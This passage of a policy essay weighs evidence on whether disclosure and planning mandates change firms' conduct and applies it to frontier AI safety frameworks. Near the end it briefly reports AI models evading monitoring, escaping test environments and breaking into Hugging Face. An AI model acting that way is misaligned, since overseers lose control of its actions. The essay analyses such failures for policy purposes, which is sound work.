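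The same employee had spent about a year arguing for the changes before Anthropic adopted them. A senior employee can rewrite a threshold that outsiders can only criticise. Whether this makes frameworks safer depends on the employee's judgment and on what the company rewards, since staff who find a commitment inconvenient are also best placed to remove it.

Anthropic's employees may gain some formal power too. Under the S-1, they will receive a special class of shares that can vote on limited matters. Mowshowitz reads the arrangement as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. Employees could use this power to defend a safety commitment, though they will also own shares that might lose value if the company delays a model.

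An employee who finds a breach can report it under SB 53's whistleblower protections, but may prefer to fix the problem without going to the state, so internal channels also matter. When the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked Anthropic about its whistleblowing policy, the company indicated that it had an unpublished policy and expected to share more soon. This response is a small sign that outside readers can prompt a developer to explain itself.

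Private plaintiffs have shown less interest in the details of frameworks. Hunt sued OpenAI for defective design, failure to warn, negligence and public nuisance, and asked a federal court to keep its products out of Hawaii until it adopted safety measures it had itself called for. Among other things, he wanted OpenAI to restore its pledge to spend 20% of its computing resources on safety research, and to implement the "safety framework" in its publication *Planning for AGI and Beyond*.

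That publication is a general essay about OpenAI's approach to very capable AI, not the Preparedness Framework, which sets out thresholds and safeguards. A judge would struggle to decide whether OpenAI had implemented the essay, but could check fairly easily whether it had spent 20% of its computing resources on a particular purpose. OpenAI first responded that the case raised a "political question" for Congress and the president.

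Hunt's suit therefore shows that a plaintiff may try to hold a developer to its published statements, but it gives little evidence that plaintiffs study safety frameworks. A court order to withdraw a product would hurt OpenAI far more than a $1 million fine, but to win such an order, a private plaintiff would normally have to show a personal injury or an imminent threat of one.

### Readers and their leverage

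| Audience | Evidence of reading | Leverage over the developer |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Signatories must send it the unredacted framework; this proves delivery, not reading | Strong: it can impose fines and restrict or withdraw a model |
| California's attorney general and Office of Emergency Services | The state's complaint accuses OpenAI of breaking its internal policies | Moderate: the attorney general can issue subpoenas, sue and seek fines |
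| New York's new office | None to expect yet, as the act takes effect in January 2027 | Moderate from 2027: fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations |
| Legislators | California's law built on voluntary frameworks | Strong as a legislature, weak as individuals |
| Researchers | Detailed comparisons and grades for twelve frameworks | Weak directly; they affect reputations and inform other readers |
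| Watchdogs and journalists | A log of policy changes; press coverage of OpenAI's 2025 revision | Weak directly; they alert people with more power |
| Rival developers | Similar wording, an industry comparison and clauses about competitors | Considerable, but a careless rival can become an excuse for weaker safeguards |
| Insurers | Only indirect: Anthropic doubts that they could cover a catastrophe | Weak for catastrophic risk, because they can cap or exclude it |
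| Investors | Levine's letter responded to Anthropic's own statements about risk, not clearly to its framework | Weak at Anthropic, where founders hold 50.1% of general votes |
| Large customers | The Pentagon dispute concerned terms of use, not a framework | Strong, but a customer may demand fewer restrictions |
| Employees | An Anthropic employee described how the old requirements affected safety work | Strong: they can revise the text, report a breach or leave |
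| Private plaintiffs | Hunt relied on an essay and a magazine's account of a revision | Weak unless a court grants an order |

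## Do firms change their conduct when they must report results?

Firms usually do change their conduct, though the change tends to be modest. Several of the best studies find that when a government makes firms publish facts about a harm, such as mine injuries or carbon emissions, the harm falls by roughly 8 to 14%. But a famous finding about restaurant hygiene has not held up well, and publishing hospitals' heart surgery results seems to have done more harm than good.

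A firm that improves after a new reporting law might have improved anyway, so most of the studies compare firms that the law covers with similar firms that it does not. Suppose yearly injuries fall from 10 to 7 at the average covered mine, and from 10 to 8 at the average mine the law does not cover. Researchers would credit the law with preventing one injury a year at the average covered mine, because the other two would probably have been avoided anyway. This method, which economists call difference-in-differences, assumes that both groups would have changed equally without the law, so the estimate can be wrong if something else affects only one group.

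*Mandatory CSR and sustainability reporting* (Christensen, Hail and Leuz, 2021), a review of this research, describes four ways a reporting duty can change conduct. Investors may watch managers more closely, good conduct may matter more for profits, the public may put pressure on the firm, and managers may learn from their rivals' reports. Managers may also learn just by measuring their own performance. Some studies can separate these mechanisms, which is useful because AI developers face some pressures much more than others.

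### Customers

Food labels slightly change what people eat, and they also change what manufacturers sell. *A Meta-Analysis of Food Labeling Effects on Consumer Diet Behaviors* (Shangguan et al., 2019) pooled the results of 60 studies from 11 countries. Labels reduced people's energy intake by 6.6% and fat intake by 10.6%, and raised their vegetable intake by 13.5%. They did not significantly change intake of sodium, saturated fat or fruit, according to the World Obesity Federation's summary. But manufacturers reduced the sodium in their products by 8.9% and the artificial trans fat by 64.3%, so shoppers who never read labels also get the reformulated products.

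The figures for manufacturers are much less certain than those for diets. Only four studies measured sodium and three measured trans fat, and the true effect on sodium could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6% to 17.3%. Researchers have since done more work on manufacturers, but it is concentrated in Australia and New Zealand, which were the subject of 21 of the 39 studies reviewed in *Front-of-Package Nutrition Labeling and Its Impact on Food Industry Practices* (2023).

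Evidence from Chile helps explain why a manufacturer would change a recipe. Since June 2016, packaged foods there have had to carry a warning label if they exceed legal limits, initially 22.5 grams of sugar or 350 kilocalories per 100 grams. Barahona, Otero and Otero (2023), in *Equilibrium Effects of Food Labeling Policies*, studied breakfast cereals using sales records from Walmart, Chile's largest food retailer. Sales of labelled cereals fell by 26.4% relative to unlabelled ones. Sales of cereals that shoppers had wrongly believed to be low in calories fell by about 40% and stayed down. Sales of cereals that shoppers already knew were high in calories recovered within about six months.

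Manufacturers responded by changing recipes to avoid the warning. In 2016, 55 cereals exceeded the calorie limit. By 2018, 13 of them had dropped below it, eight of them stopping right at the limit. Of 27 cereals that exceeded the sugar limit, nine dropped below it, six of them only just. Average sugar content fell by 11.5% and average calories by 2.8%. In the researchers' economic model, consumers gained 70% more from the policy than they would have if manufacturers had kept their prices and recipes the same.

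Barahona and colleagues compared recipes before and after the law without a comparison group, and the law also banned advertising labelled foods to children and selling them in schools. Manufacturers may already have been cutting sugar, though a general trend would not explain why so many cereal recipes ended up just inside the legal limit. *Food Labeling Policies*, a follow-up by Barahona, Otero and Otero Ruiz-Tagle covering more foods, found that manufacturers clustered below the limits much more in some categories than in others, probably because some recipes are harder to change.

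One drawback of thresholds is that the labelling law gives a manufacturer no reason to cut a cereal's sugar from 22 grams to 12. But Chile's government set the limits, so a manufacturer could avoid the warning only by changing the food, whereas an AI developer can rewrite its own threshold.

Restaurant grades were for years the best-known evidence that disclosure can protect people's health. Los Angeles County introduced its A, B and C cards in January 1998. In 2003 the economists Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie reported that inspection scores then rose, that diners paid more attention to hygiene, and that hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by 20% relative to the rest of California. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019), Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader report that the hospital finding came up in 61% of the debates they identified about adopting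 similar grades.

Ho and colleagues got the same result when they repeated the analysis on five years of data, but it did not hold when they extended the hospital data to cover 1983 to 2009. Southern California had one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history before the grades were introduced, so admissions there were already falling from a 1994 peak. When Ho and colleagues applied the 2003 method to other southern counties, which had not changed their grading, they found nearly the same apparent effect. The effect also disappeared when they dropped the method's assumption that food poisoning and other digestive illnesses followed the same trend in the rest of California.

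In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion but accepted that the fall in admissions is not statistically significant when they compare Los Angeles with the rest of Southern California. They suggest that the Los Angeles rule may have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. That is possible, but it does not explain why admissions began to fall several years before the grades were introduced.

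Grades may still be useful. Ho and colleagues noted in an earlier version of their paper that the better research designs could miss a substantial effect, and they did not re-examine the findings about inspection scores and diners. But higher scores may not mean cleaner kitchens, because the Transparency Policy Project reports some evidence that inspectors became more lenient over time. Fung and colleagues rated these grades as one of three highly effective disclosures, which now looks too generous.

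There is better evidence that diners respond to hygiene scores when they see them. *Digitizing Disclosure* describes researchers' work with San Francisco and the review site Yelp. Posting the scores on Yelp reduced purchase intentions at low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to others, and a prominent alert reduced them by a further 9%. Restaurants that received an alert were less likely to receive another. A worried diner can easily eat elsewhere, but few of an AI developer's customers have a comparable reason to leave.

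### Investors

Investors may react to a result that customers ignore, sometimes only when it appears in a familiar place. After a disaster at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners in April 2010, Congress required mine owners registered with the SEC to include their safety records in their financial reports. The federal mine safety agency had published the same records on its website since 2000, so the law added almost no new information. It mainly put the records in front of more people and combined them across each owner's mines.

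*The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) compared mines belonging to SEC-registered owners with other American mines. After the disclosure law took effect, safety citations per inspection hour fell by 11% at the registered owners' mines relative to the others, and injuries fell by 13%. The safety improvements reduced coal miners' hourly output, which raised labour costs by about 0.9% of revenue.

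One reason managers cared may be that investors reacted. If an inspector finds an imminent danger, the owner must report it to the SEC within four business days. The owner's share price fell by an average of 0.41% around these reports, or about $4 million for a company worth $1 billion. Mutual funds also reduced their holdings, particularly funds that advertise socially responsible investment. Both reactions were stronger when a citation appeared in an SEC filing as well as on the safety agency's website. Christensen, Hail and Leuz report that banks and brokers accounted for about half of the downloads of these filings and the news media for about a quarter.

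The main rival explanation is that the disaster itself caused the improvement, because public anger may have fallen hardest on large listed companies. Christensen, Floyd and colleagues show that the two groups of mines had followed similar trends from 2000 until the law passed in 2010, and had responded alike to a 2006 safety law that applied to every mine and followed similar accidents. Both findings make this explanation less likely but can't exclude it, since the anger in 2010 may have been different. The evidence that investors caused the improvement is also indirect, because the researchers could not observe why managers acted.

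British carbon reporting provides a similar test. Since October 2013, listed companies incorporated in the UK have had to state their total greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. Power plants, steel mills and other sites covered by the EU's carbon market already reported their emissions to a public register, but readers had to work out which company owned each site. *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) matched sites to their owners across ten years of data. It found that British companies cut their emissions by about 8% relative to listed companies elsewhere in Europe, with no significant change in their gross margins. The size of the effect is more surprising because more than two thirds of the British companies had already taken part in a voluntary disclosure scheme.

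The estimate depends a good deal on how researchers design the comparison. A 2020 draft of the same paper put the reduction at 14 to 18%. The British rules also introduced other environmental reporting at the same time. The data cover only European sites, so companies could have moved some emissions outside Europe undetected. It is also unclear what put pressure on companies. Christensen, Hail and Leuz describe two other studies of the British rules; one points to investors and the other to comparison with rival companies.

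Both cases suggest that lawmakers could make better use of the safety results AI developers already publish. A publicly traded developer might take a poor test result more seriously if it had to repeat the result in its annual report, where analysts would see it. The effect would probably be weaker at a company like Anthropic, whose investors will have little control.

### Local communities and officials

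Fracking operators pump fluid underground to release oil and gas from rock, and the wells bring up large amounts of toxic, salty wastewater. From about 2010, many American states made operators disclose each new well's location, its operator and the chemicals used. The rules did not require operators to report how much they polluted, so the researchers had to measure pollution separately.

In *Internalizing Externalities*, Bonetti, Leuz and Michelon (2025) tested whether fracking companies polluted less once disclosure became mandatory. They used 325,351 readings of surface water from 2,209 watersheds between 2006 and 2019, and looked for salts typical of fracking wastewater. After disclosure began, salt concentrations fell by 9 to 14% relative to nearby watersheds without fracking. Concentrations usually spike three to six months after drilling starts, when a well produces the most wastewater,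 and these spikes shrank by 22%. Companies also had fewer spills. They drilled slightly fewer wells, but most of the improvement came from handling wastewater more carefully.

Bonetti and colleagues found no similar decline in pollutants unrelated to fracking, or in places that had only conventional drilling, so it is unlikely that water was simply getting cleaner everywhere. States chose when to adopt their rules and may have acted when public concern was already rising, but the researchers tested for this and concluded that the timing was plausibly unrelated. A 2023 version of the study gave a slightly wider range of 9 to 17%.

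Local pressure seems to explain much of the change. After the rules took effect, newspapers wrote more about fracking's environmental impact, anti-fracking groups gained volunteers and protests became more common. Water quality improved more in counties that had a local newspaper or environmental group. Those counties may differ from others in many ways, so the evidence for local pressure is weaker than the overall estimate. But the explanation fits the timing, and pressure seems to have worked even though residents could rarely trace pollution to a particular company.

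Of these cases, fracking is in one respect the closest to a safety framework, because operators disclosed what they were doing instead of a measured harm. However, they disclosed facts, while a safety framework makes promises. Another difference is that residents can organise against a nearby well. The potential victims of an AI catastrophe live everywhere, so no local newspaper or neighbourhood group has a special reason to follow a developer's safeguards.

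Publicity about one firm can also change how other firms behave. Christensen, Hail and Leuz describe a 2020 study by Johnson, which examined an American agency's press releases about violations of workplace safety rules. Where local newspapers received the releases, other firms nearby complied better and had fewer injuries. There are about a dozen frontier developers, and all of them would hear about a published violation by any one, so a single well-publicised case might influence many of them.

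In 2008 China's two main stock exchanges made some listed companies publish reports on their social responsibility, covering the environment, consumer protection and welfare. Chen, Hung and Wang (2018), as summarised by Christensen, Hail and Leuz, found that industrial wastewater and sulphur dioxide emissions fell in cities with more of these companies. The companies' profits also fell. These broad reports seem to have changed conduct without giving everyone one standard number to watch. However, local governments could have tightened their pollution rules at about the same time, which weakens the comparison between cities. Companies may also have responded because they took the reporting requirement as a sign of what the government wanted, which would make the Chinese case a poor guide to disclosure elsewhere.

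### Rivals and managers' own figures

A firm may also improve because its managers see figures they did not have before, either their own or their rivals'. The US Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program helps to separate these two explanations. More than 6,200 industrial facilities, which together produced about half of the country's emissions, had to start measuring their emissions in 2010. They first reported the figures privately to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which published them in January 2012.

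Tomar (2023), in *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking*, found that emissions from American facilities fell by 7.9% after the figures were published, relative to Canadian facilities that had disclosed theirs since 2004. Emissions did not fall significantly when the American facilities had begun measuring them and reporting them to the EPA but the figures were not yet public, so having the figures does not seem to have been enough. This second comparison is less reliable than the first, because few facilities had reported emissions before 2010 and Tomar had to estimate them for 2008 and 2009.

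Facilities appear to have cut their emissions because managers could see their rivals' figures. Suppose a cement plant emits 0.9 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of cement. That number means little to its manager until a similar plant reports only 0.7, which shows that the first plant is behind and could do better. Facilities that had higher emissions than their peers later made larger cuts. This pattern appeared only when Tomar ranked facilities by the figures managers could have seen at the time, not by newer figures that the EPA had yet to publish.

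Other evidence suggests that firms compared themselves with rivals. Differences in emissions within industries shrank by 20 to 31%, and facilities' production processes became more alike. The largest emissions cuts came from facilities whose owners often looked up rivals' financial filings. Tomar measured these lookups in the same way as Bernard and colleagues.

Managers may have made these comparisons because they feared new laws. Facilities cut emissions more in states whose senators favoured action on climate change. Tomar found no strong evidence of pressure from investors, customers or the general public. The part of the EPA's database that holds the detailed figures received just over 100,000 page views in seven and a half years, or about 1,100 a month. A small audience was apparently enough to prompt the cuts, as long as it included the people who ran competing plants.

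A weakness of the comparison with Canada is that anything that affected American facilities more than Canadian ones could look like an effect of disclosure. Cheap shale gas, for example, led American power companies to burn less coal in these years. Tomar allows for separate trends in each industry, which reduces this problem. Gas prices also don't easily explain why managers seem to have reacted to published figures but not to unpublished ones.

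This mechanism suits AI better than the others. Frontier developers are few, have staff who can understand technical results, already read one another's documents, and have good reason to worry about legislation. But managers can learn from a rival's number only if it measures the same thing as their own. If two developers test for biological risk with different questions, different amounts of help for the model and different pass marks, they cannot easily tell which of them is behind.

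Tomar's result also suggests that the incident reports and risk summaries AI developers send privately to state authorities may do little by themselves to change developers' conduct, if industrial facilities are any guide. But the EPA did not use the emissions figures to decide whether a facility could keep operating. Europe's AI Office can restrict a model based on what it reads, which gives developers more reason to care about a private report.

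### Harmful responses

A firm can often improve a published number without improving what the number is supposed to measure. In the standard example, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing heart surgery death rates for individual hospitals and surgeons in the early 1990s. Dranove and colleagues compared these states with others in 2003 and concluded that the report cards had reduced social welfare because surgeons and hospitals had an incentive to avoid very sick patients, a problem Ho and colleagues call "hospital selection effects".

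A surgeon who operates on 90 ordinary patients, each with a 2% risk of dying, and 10 very sick ones, each with a 20% risk, has an expected death rate of 3.8%. Turning away the 10 sickest would lower that rate to 2% without improving anyone's care, and the patients who most needed surgery would go without it. The states adjusted the published rates for how sick patients were, but a surgeon who examines a patient can notice dangers that the adjustment misses. Researchers must also judge how sick the patients were, which makes the damage hard to measure.

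An AI developer could similarly avoid tests that its model is likely to fail. It might choose easier questions, give the model less time or fewer tools, or leave a new danger out of the framework. The published results would look reassuring, but the developer would know less about its own model than if it had not had to publish them.

Disclosure can also push a risky activity towards firms that don't have to report it. Christensen, Hail and Leuz note that SEC-registered owners became more likely than others to close dangerous mines. That improves safety if the mines stay closed, but an unregistered owner could take over the business. They also describe a 2020 study by Rauter of European and Canadian rules requiring oil, gas and mining companies to disclose their payments to foreign governments. These companies then paid more for extraction rights, invested less and won fewer licences, while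 companies outside the rules took up some of the investment. Frontier AI research costs too much for developers to hand it easily to a small firm, but they could lose business to a foreign rival that publishes nothing.

Some costs are a normal part of improvement. Safer mines produced less per hour, Chinese companies earned less, and unlabelled cereals in Chile became 5.5% more expensive relative to labelled ones. If a reporting duty costs firms nothing, they may well have met it without changing their conduct.

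### What the successes share

| Study | Compared with | Main result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food labels in 11 countries (Shangguan and colleagues) | Varies by study | Sodium in products down 8.9%, trans fat down 64.3% | Only four and three studies of these |
| Warning labels in Chile (Barahona and colleagues) | Unlabelled cereals for sales; none for recipes | Sugar in cereals down 11.5% | One type of food, with recipes compared only before and after |
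| Restaurant grades in Los Angeles (Jin and Leslie, 2003) | Rest of California | Food-poisoning admissions down 20% | Effect vanishes against nearby counties |
| Mine safety in SEC filings (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues) | Mines whose owners don't file with the SEC | Injuries down 13% | A mining disaster prompted the law |
| UK carbon reporting (Downar and colleagues) | Listed companies elsewhere in Europe | Emissions down about 8% | Other reporting duties began at the same time |
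| US emissions reporting (Tomar) | Canadian facilities | Emissions down 7.9% | Energy markets differed between the countries |
| Fracking disclosure (Bonetti and colleagues) | Nearby watersheds without fracking | Salt concentrations down 9 to 14% | States chose when to act |
| Social responsibility reports in China (Chen, Hung and Wang) | Cities with fewer covered companies | Wastewater and sulphur dioxide down, profits down | Local rules may have changed too |
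| Heart surgery report cards (Dranove and colleagues) | Other states | Lower social welfare | Hard to measure how sick patients were |

These figures are probably somewhat high. The British and fracking estimates both shrank as the researchers revised their work, and the restaurant result largely disappeared when others checked it. Christensen, Hail and Leuz also caution that most of these laws required one specific kind of information and that legislators passed many of them to change conduct, so a broad reporting duty might have less effect.

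The successful cases tend to share four features. Firms usually had to report a standard number, such as tonnes of carbon or grams of sugar. Readers could compare that number between firms. People who saw it could hurt the firm by buying another cereal, selling shares, protesting or passing a law. Managers had a way to improve, such as changing a recipe or handling wastewater more carefully. The fracking and Chinese cases show that a standard number isn't necessary, although fracking operators did disclose precise facts.

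Heart surgery report cards had all four features and still did harm. A fifth condition therefore seems to matter: the number should be hard to improve without improving the conduct behind it. Surgeons can improve their figures by choosing healthier patients. A steel mill can cheat on its carbon figures, but it can't honestly lower them just by choosing its customers.

Of the five features, a safety framework clearly has only one, which is that the developer has ways to improve. It partly has another, an audience that can hurt the developer, mainly officials and employees. It contains no standard number, so readers can compare developers' promises but not their performance. Developers can also improve a framework's wording much more easily than the conduct it describes.

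System cards do somewhat better than frameworks because they report test results, although developers choose the tests. If legislators want disclosure to have the kind of effect it had in mines and factories, common tests with published scores look more promising than longer frameworks. Even if such tests worked, an effect of the usual size would reduce the risk by only about a tenth.

Fatal mining disasters are too rare to show from year to year which mines are safe, so mine owners must also disclose citations for violations that might lead to one. AI catastrophes are rarer still, but developers do have smaller failures, such as a model that evades monitoring or gets out of a test environment, and the number of these may also be worth publishing. California already collects reports of the most serious ones. If it published the count for each developer, using one definition for all, managers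 could see how they compared with their rivals, though they would also have a reason to look less hard for failures.

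## Do firms change their conduct when they must publish a plan?

Firms sometimes change their conduct when they must publish a plan, though the evidence is thinner than for laws that make them report results. American laws that made factories plan how to use fewer toxic chemicals seem to have reduced pollution, but in the best-known case the plans stayed secret. Laws that make companies publish statements about forced labour have a more mixed record. AI developers have taken expensive precautions when a model reached a threshold in their frameworks, but it is hard to tell whether they would have done so anyway.

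### Ordering firms to plan

A government that wants less pollution can tell a factory which filter to install or how much it may emit. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) describes another option, in which the government orders the factory to study its own risks and write a plan for reducing them, but leaves the content largely to its managers. This approach suits problems where officials can't easily measure the harm, and where firms differ so much or change so fast that no single technical rule would fit.

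Frontier AI fits this description well. Officials can't measure a developer's contribution to a catastrophe that hasn't happened, and testing methods go out of date within months. SB 53 is essentially management-based regulation with a duty to publish the plan.

Coglianese and Lazer divide the firm's choice into two decisions, first whether to pay for planning and then whether to carry out the plan. Suppose a plant would have to spend $20,000 to study its use of chemicals, and expects a one in four chance of finding a change that saves $50,000. The expected saving is $12,500, less than the study costs, so the plant doesn't do the study. If the state requires the study and it finds the change, the plant will adopt the change without further orders, because the study is already paid for and the change saves money.

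Safety measures often don't pay for themselves, and a $1 million fine won't persuade a developer that cares only about money to adopt a measure that costs $50 million. Coglianese and Lazer think that in most cases firms don't have enough reason to plan properly or to follow through, so the government has to enforce both.

Enforcing the plan can also discourage a firm from looking for problems. In one of their examples, a firm has a 10% chance of discovering something that would earn it $1 million, so planning is worth $100,000 to it. If there is also a 10% chance of discovering a problem that the regulator would make it spend $2 million to fix, planning loses the firm $100,000 on average, and it would rather not know. SB 53 limits this effect by requiring developers to address ten topics, but each developer still decides how hard to look for dangers it would have to act on.

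### Plans to use fewer toxic chemicals

Massachusetts has one of the best-known planning laws. In the 1980s, residents of Woburn blamed toxic contamination for a cluster of childhood leukaemia cases, and by the end of the decade an environmental group looked likely to win a ban on many chemicals. *Management-Based Strategies* (Coglianese and Nash, 2006) describes how industry negotiated a planning law to avoid the ban. The legislature passed the law unanimously in 1989.

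Massachusetts law requires plants that use large amounts of toxic chemicals to trace them through the factory, write a plan to use less, and get a state-authorised planner to certify the plan. Plants don't have to follow the plan or show it to the public, but about 80% of those in one survey said they had carried out at least some of the projects they identified. The state credited the law with part of a 41% fall in the use of toxic chemicals between 1990 and 1999. But toxic emissions also fell faster than the national average in many New England states without a comparable law, so Massachusetts might have improved anyway.

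Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, made a better comparison, using data on just over 31,000 manufacturing plants. Fourteen states had adopted planning laws of this kind, and she compared the plants covered by them with plants elsewhere. The covered plants had larger falls in the total weight of toxic chemicals they released. They were also more likely to cut pollution at its source, for instance by changing a process to produce less waste.

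Her data came from the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register to which plants in every state had to report their releases. Because both groups had to report, publishing results can't explain the difference between them, so this is good evidence that planning itself had an effect. But the managers in both groups already had a public number to reduce, which AI developers don't have.

Bui and Kapon (2011), in *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior*, followed nearly 6,500 plants from 1988 to 2003 and estimated that state pollution-prevention programmes reduced the average plant's yearly toxic releases by 11 to 15%. This reduction is about the same size as the effects of publishing results, but the programmes included technical advice, seminars, grants and awards, so it can't all be attributed to planning.

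They also found that plants learned more from programmes that reached other firms in their industry than from programmes in neighbouring states. This is encouraging for AI, because developers read one another's frameworks. But filing fees and penalties for not reporting affected only chemicals that regulators could easily monitor. A fine might therefore do more to make a developer publish a report on time than to make it protect its model weights, because outsiders can't see how well the weights are protected.

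A plan's effect also depends on what kind of action it leads to. *The Impact of Pollution Prevention* compared the chemicals a plant targeted with its other chemicals, and with the same chemicals at other plants in the industry. The average project to cut pollution at its source reduced releases of the targeted chemicals by 9 to 16% in its first year. Changing raw materials had a large effect, while better inventory control had no detectable effect. A safety framework that mainly produced more meetings and record-keeping could be just as ineffective.

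### Plans to prevent contamination and accidents

Food-safety plans resemble AI frameworks more closely than chemical-reduction plans do. Since the late 1990s, American meat and poultry plants have had to list the hazards in their production process, choose the points at which to control them, set a limit at each point, and say what they will do if they breach it. An AI developer's framework similarly lists dangerous capabilities, tests, thresholds and responses.

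Many of the early plans were poor. The US Department of Agriculture reviewed 47 plants in depth in 2000 and 2001 and found significant violations at 44 of them. In 42 cases, the plant's hazard analysis was incomplete. The department had inspectors at every plant, but according to an official report cited by Coglianese and Lazer, they could judge only whether the plant followed its plan, not whether the plan was any good. Officials in the two largest inspection offices thought they could need up to five more years to review all the plans in their areas.

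Contamination nevertheless fell. The department found 10 to 60% less salmonella than before the rules, depending on the type of meat, and infections from the seven bacteria that federal health officials tracked fell by 23% between 1996 and 2001. These comparisons have no control group, so something else might have caused the improvement. The department also set limits on salmonella and tested for it, which may have reduced contamination more than the written plans did. If so, the lesson for AI is again that developers need common tests.

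The record on industrial accidents is harder to interpret. After a chemical leak at Bhopal in India killed more than 2,000 people in 1984, American regulators began to require firms that handle dangerous chemicals to study what could go wrong and plan how to prevent it. Damage claims in the industry fell by 40% between 1987 and 1997, but the first of these rules dates from 1992, halfway through that period.

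Coglianese and Nash review research on environmental management systems, the internal rules and procedures firms use to pursue environmental goals. Most of the studies they describe link these systems to better environmental performance. However, several rely on managers' reports about their own plants, and well-run firms may be more likely to adopt a system. In one British study, sites with these systems kept better records and trained more workers than similar sites but had no fewer accidents or enforcement actions, which should worry supporters of safety frameworks.

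### Statements about forced labour

Unlike the Massachusetts plans, statements about forced labour are public. Since 2012, California has required large retailers and manufacturers to disclose what they do, if anything, to keep slavery and human trafficking out of their supply chains. The UK's Modern Slavery Act of 2015 requires companies with a turnover of at least £36 million to publish an annual statement. A company can comply with either law by stating that it does nothing.

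Compliance in Britain has been poor. An independent review commissioned by the government estimated in 2019 that about 40% of the companies covered were not complying at all. The government could seek a court order against a company that published nothing, but could not fine it.

Birkey and colleagues found in 2018 that most of the retailers they studied had responded to California's law, but that their statements were more symbolic than substantive. Guoman She, an accounting researcher, studied companies' conduct and found in 2022 that those covered by the law did more to check their suppliers, and that the suppliers' human rights records improved. Both findings could be right, since a company may improve its checks while its lawyers prefer to reveal little about them. An uninformative statement therefore doesn't prove that a company's conduct has stayed the same.

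SB 53 is stronger than either law in that an AI developer can't comply by announcing that it has no framework. The developer must publish one and follow it, although the framework can still be weak.

### Bank privacy notices

A firm can learn about itself by writing a public document. Peter Swire, a law professor and former chief adviser on privacy to President Clinton, argued this in *The Surprising Virtues of the New Financial Privacy Law* (Swire, 2002). He repeated the argument to regulators in *Comment on Interagency Proposal to Consider Alternative Forms of Privacy Notices* (Swire, 2004).

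A 1999 law made American banks and other financial firms tell customers every year how they shared personal data, and let customers refuse some kinds of sharing. Firms sent out at least a billion notices in 2001. The most common estimate was that 5% of customers opted out, and some estimates were below 1%. Banks complained about the cost, and privacy advocates said the notices were unreadable.

Swire argued that the notices would have been useful even if nobody had opted out. To write one, a bank had to learn where its customers' data went, and many banks had never checked. Some found practices they decided to stop. Bank of America, his public example, stopped sharing customers' data with outside companies. Many firms also appointed a chief privacy officer to ask whether new projects were consistent with what the firm had told its customers.

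Swire had worked on the law in government, and he relied mostly on conversations with people in the industry. The headline of the news article he cites for Bank of America's decision, "Cost of Compliance Could Deter Data-Sharing", suggests another possible explanation, that the bank wanted to avoid the expense of handling opt-outs. In a survey of 100 online financial institutions in 2000, 44 said they did not share data with outside parties as the law defined them, but 30 of those 44 reserved the right to share it with marketing partners.

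Still, writing a plan could plausibly make a firm examine itself even if no outsider reads it, provided the plan is detailed. Swire thought a short summary would communicate better with customers but do much less to make a bank examine itself, so he wanted banks to produce both a summary and a detailed version. By the same reasoning, a developer probably learns more from writing its full framework than from writing the summary that Europe asks it to publish.

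Developers that had frameworks before 2026 had already done much of this work, so they should learn less from a legal duty than newcomers do. The duty may still make them consider topics they had left out. Anthropic, which has had a published policy since 2023, wrote a separate document to comply with California's law, but that doesn't necessarily mean it changed its practices.

### What the frameworks have changed

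The best evidence that frameworks matter comes from cases where a developer took expensive precautions because of its own threshold. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards, including systems that screen conversations for help with weapons, and tighter security for the model's weights. Anthropic had not established that the model had crossed its weapons threshold, but could no longer rule it out. Two months later OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology and added safeguards, without definitive evidence that it could help a novice make a biological weapon.

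Both companies chose caution when in doubt, although no American law yet required them to have a framework. OpenAI's decision also followed earlier warnings. METR notes that the company had described a previous system, before safeguards, as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats.

OpenAI's decision about Astra in August 2026 went further because it paused some of the company's internal work on the model until OpenAI could introduce stronger security controls. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that OpenAI had found that Astra had reached a threshold at which it might carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself.

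This is roughly what OpenAI's framework would lead one to expect. In the version METR compared, a model needs safeguards before release at the "High" level and during development at the "Critical" level, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. OpenAI said its stronger security for training and testing had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" and used a meaningful amount of computing power. It gave no figures, and it was asking California at the time to impose stricter security rules on the industry, so it had some reason to stress how much it had done.

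But developers have also changed the rules when a threshold was near. Eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard the model would have to meet, so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic may have had a good reason, since it is very hard to stop a skilled employee who needs access to the weights to do their job. In this case the framework led to real safeguards, but Anthropic also adjusted the framework to suit what it could do.

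Developers can sometimes avoid a threshold without rewriting it. Most thresholds depend on words such as "significantly" or "meaningfully", so managers have to decide whether a test result counts. Microsoft says it uses qualitative thresholds because they offer "important flexibility" while the science is still developing. That is reasonable, but the flexibility also lets a company under commercial pressure decide that a worrying result falls just short of the threshold. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex also centered on ambiguous wording.

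Outsiders can notice a changed threshold more easily than a reinterpreted one, because they can compare it with the old text. They would learn of a reinterpretation only if the developer published enough of its test results and reasoning for someone to disagree. Developers also have much more reason to announce a burdensome precaution than to announce that they found a rationale for skipping one. The known cases therefore probably make frameworks look more effective than they are.

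### Whether developers would have acted anyway

Even when a firm clearly takes costly action, its framework may not be the cause. Coglianese and Nash describe a Louisiana Pacific timber plant that introduced an environmental management system and then found a way to recycle its wood chips. But the company had adopted the system after the Environmental Protection Agency sued it over illegal air pollution. The lawsuit may have persuaded managers to take the environment seriously, in which case they might have made the same improvements without the system.

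OpenAI's pause is also hard to attribute to its framework. The company had lost control of its models only a month earlier, when they broke into Hugging Face. That gave it good reason to tighten security before working on a more capable model, whatever its framework said. It also had legislators, customers and its own staff to reassure.

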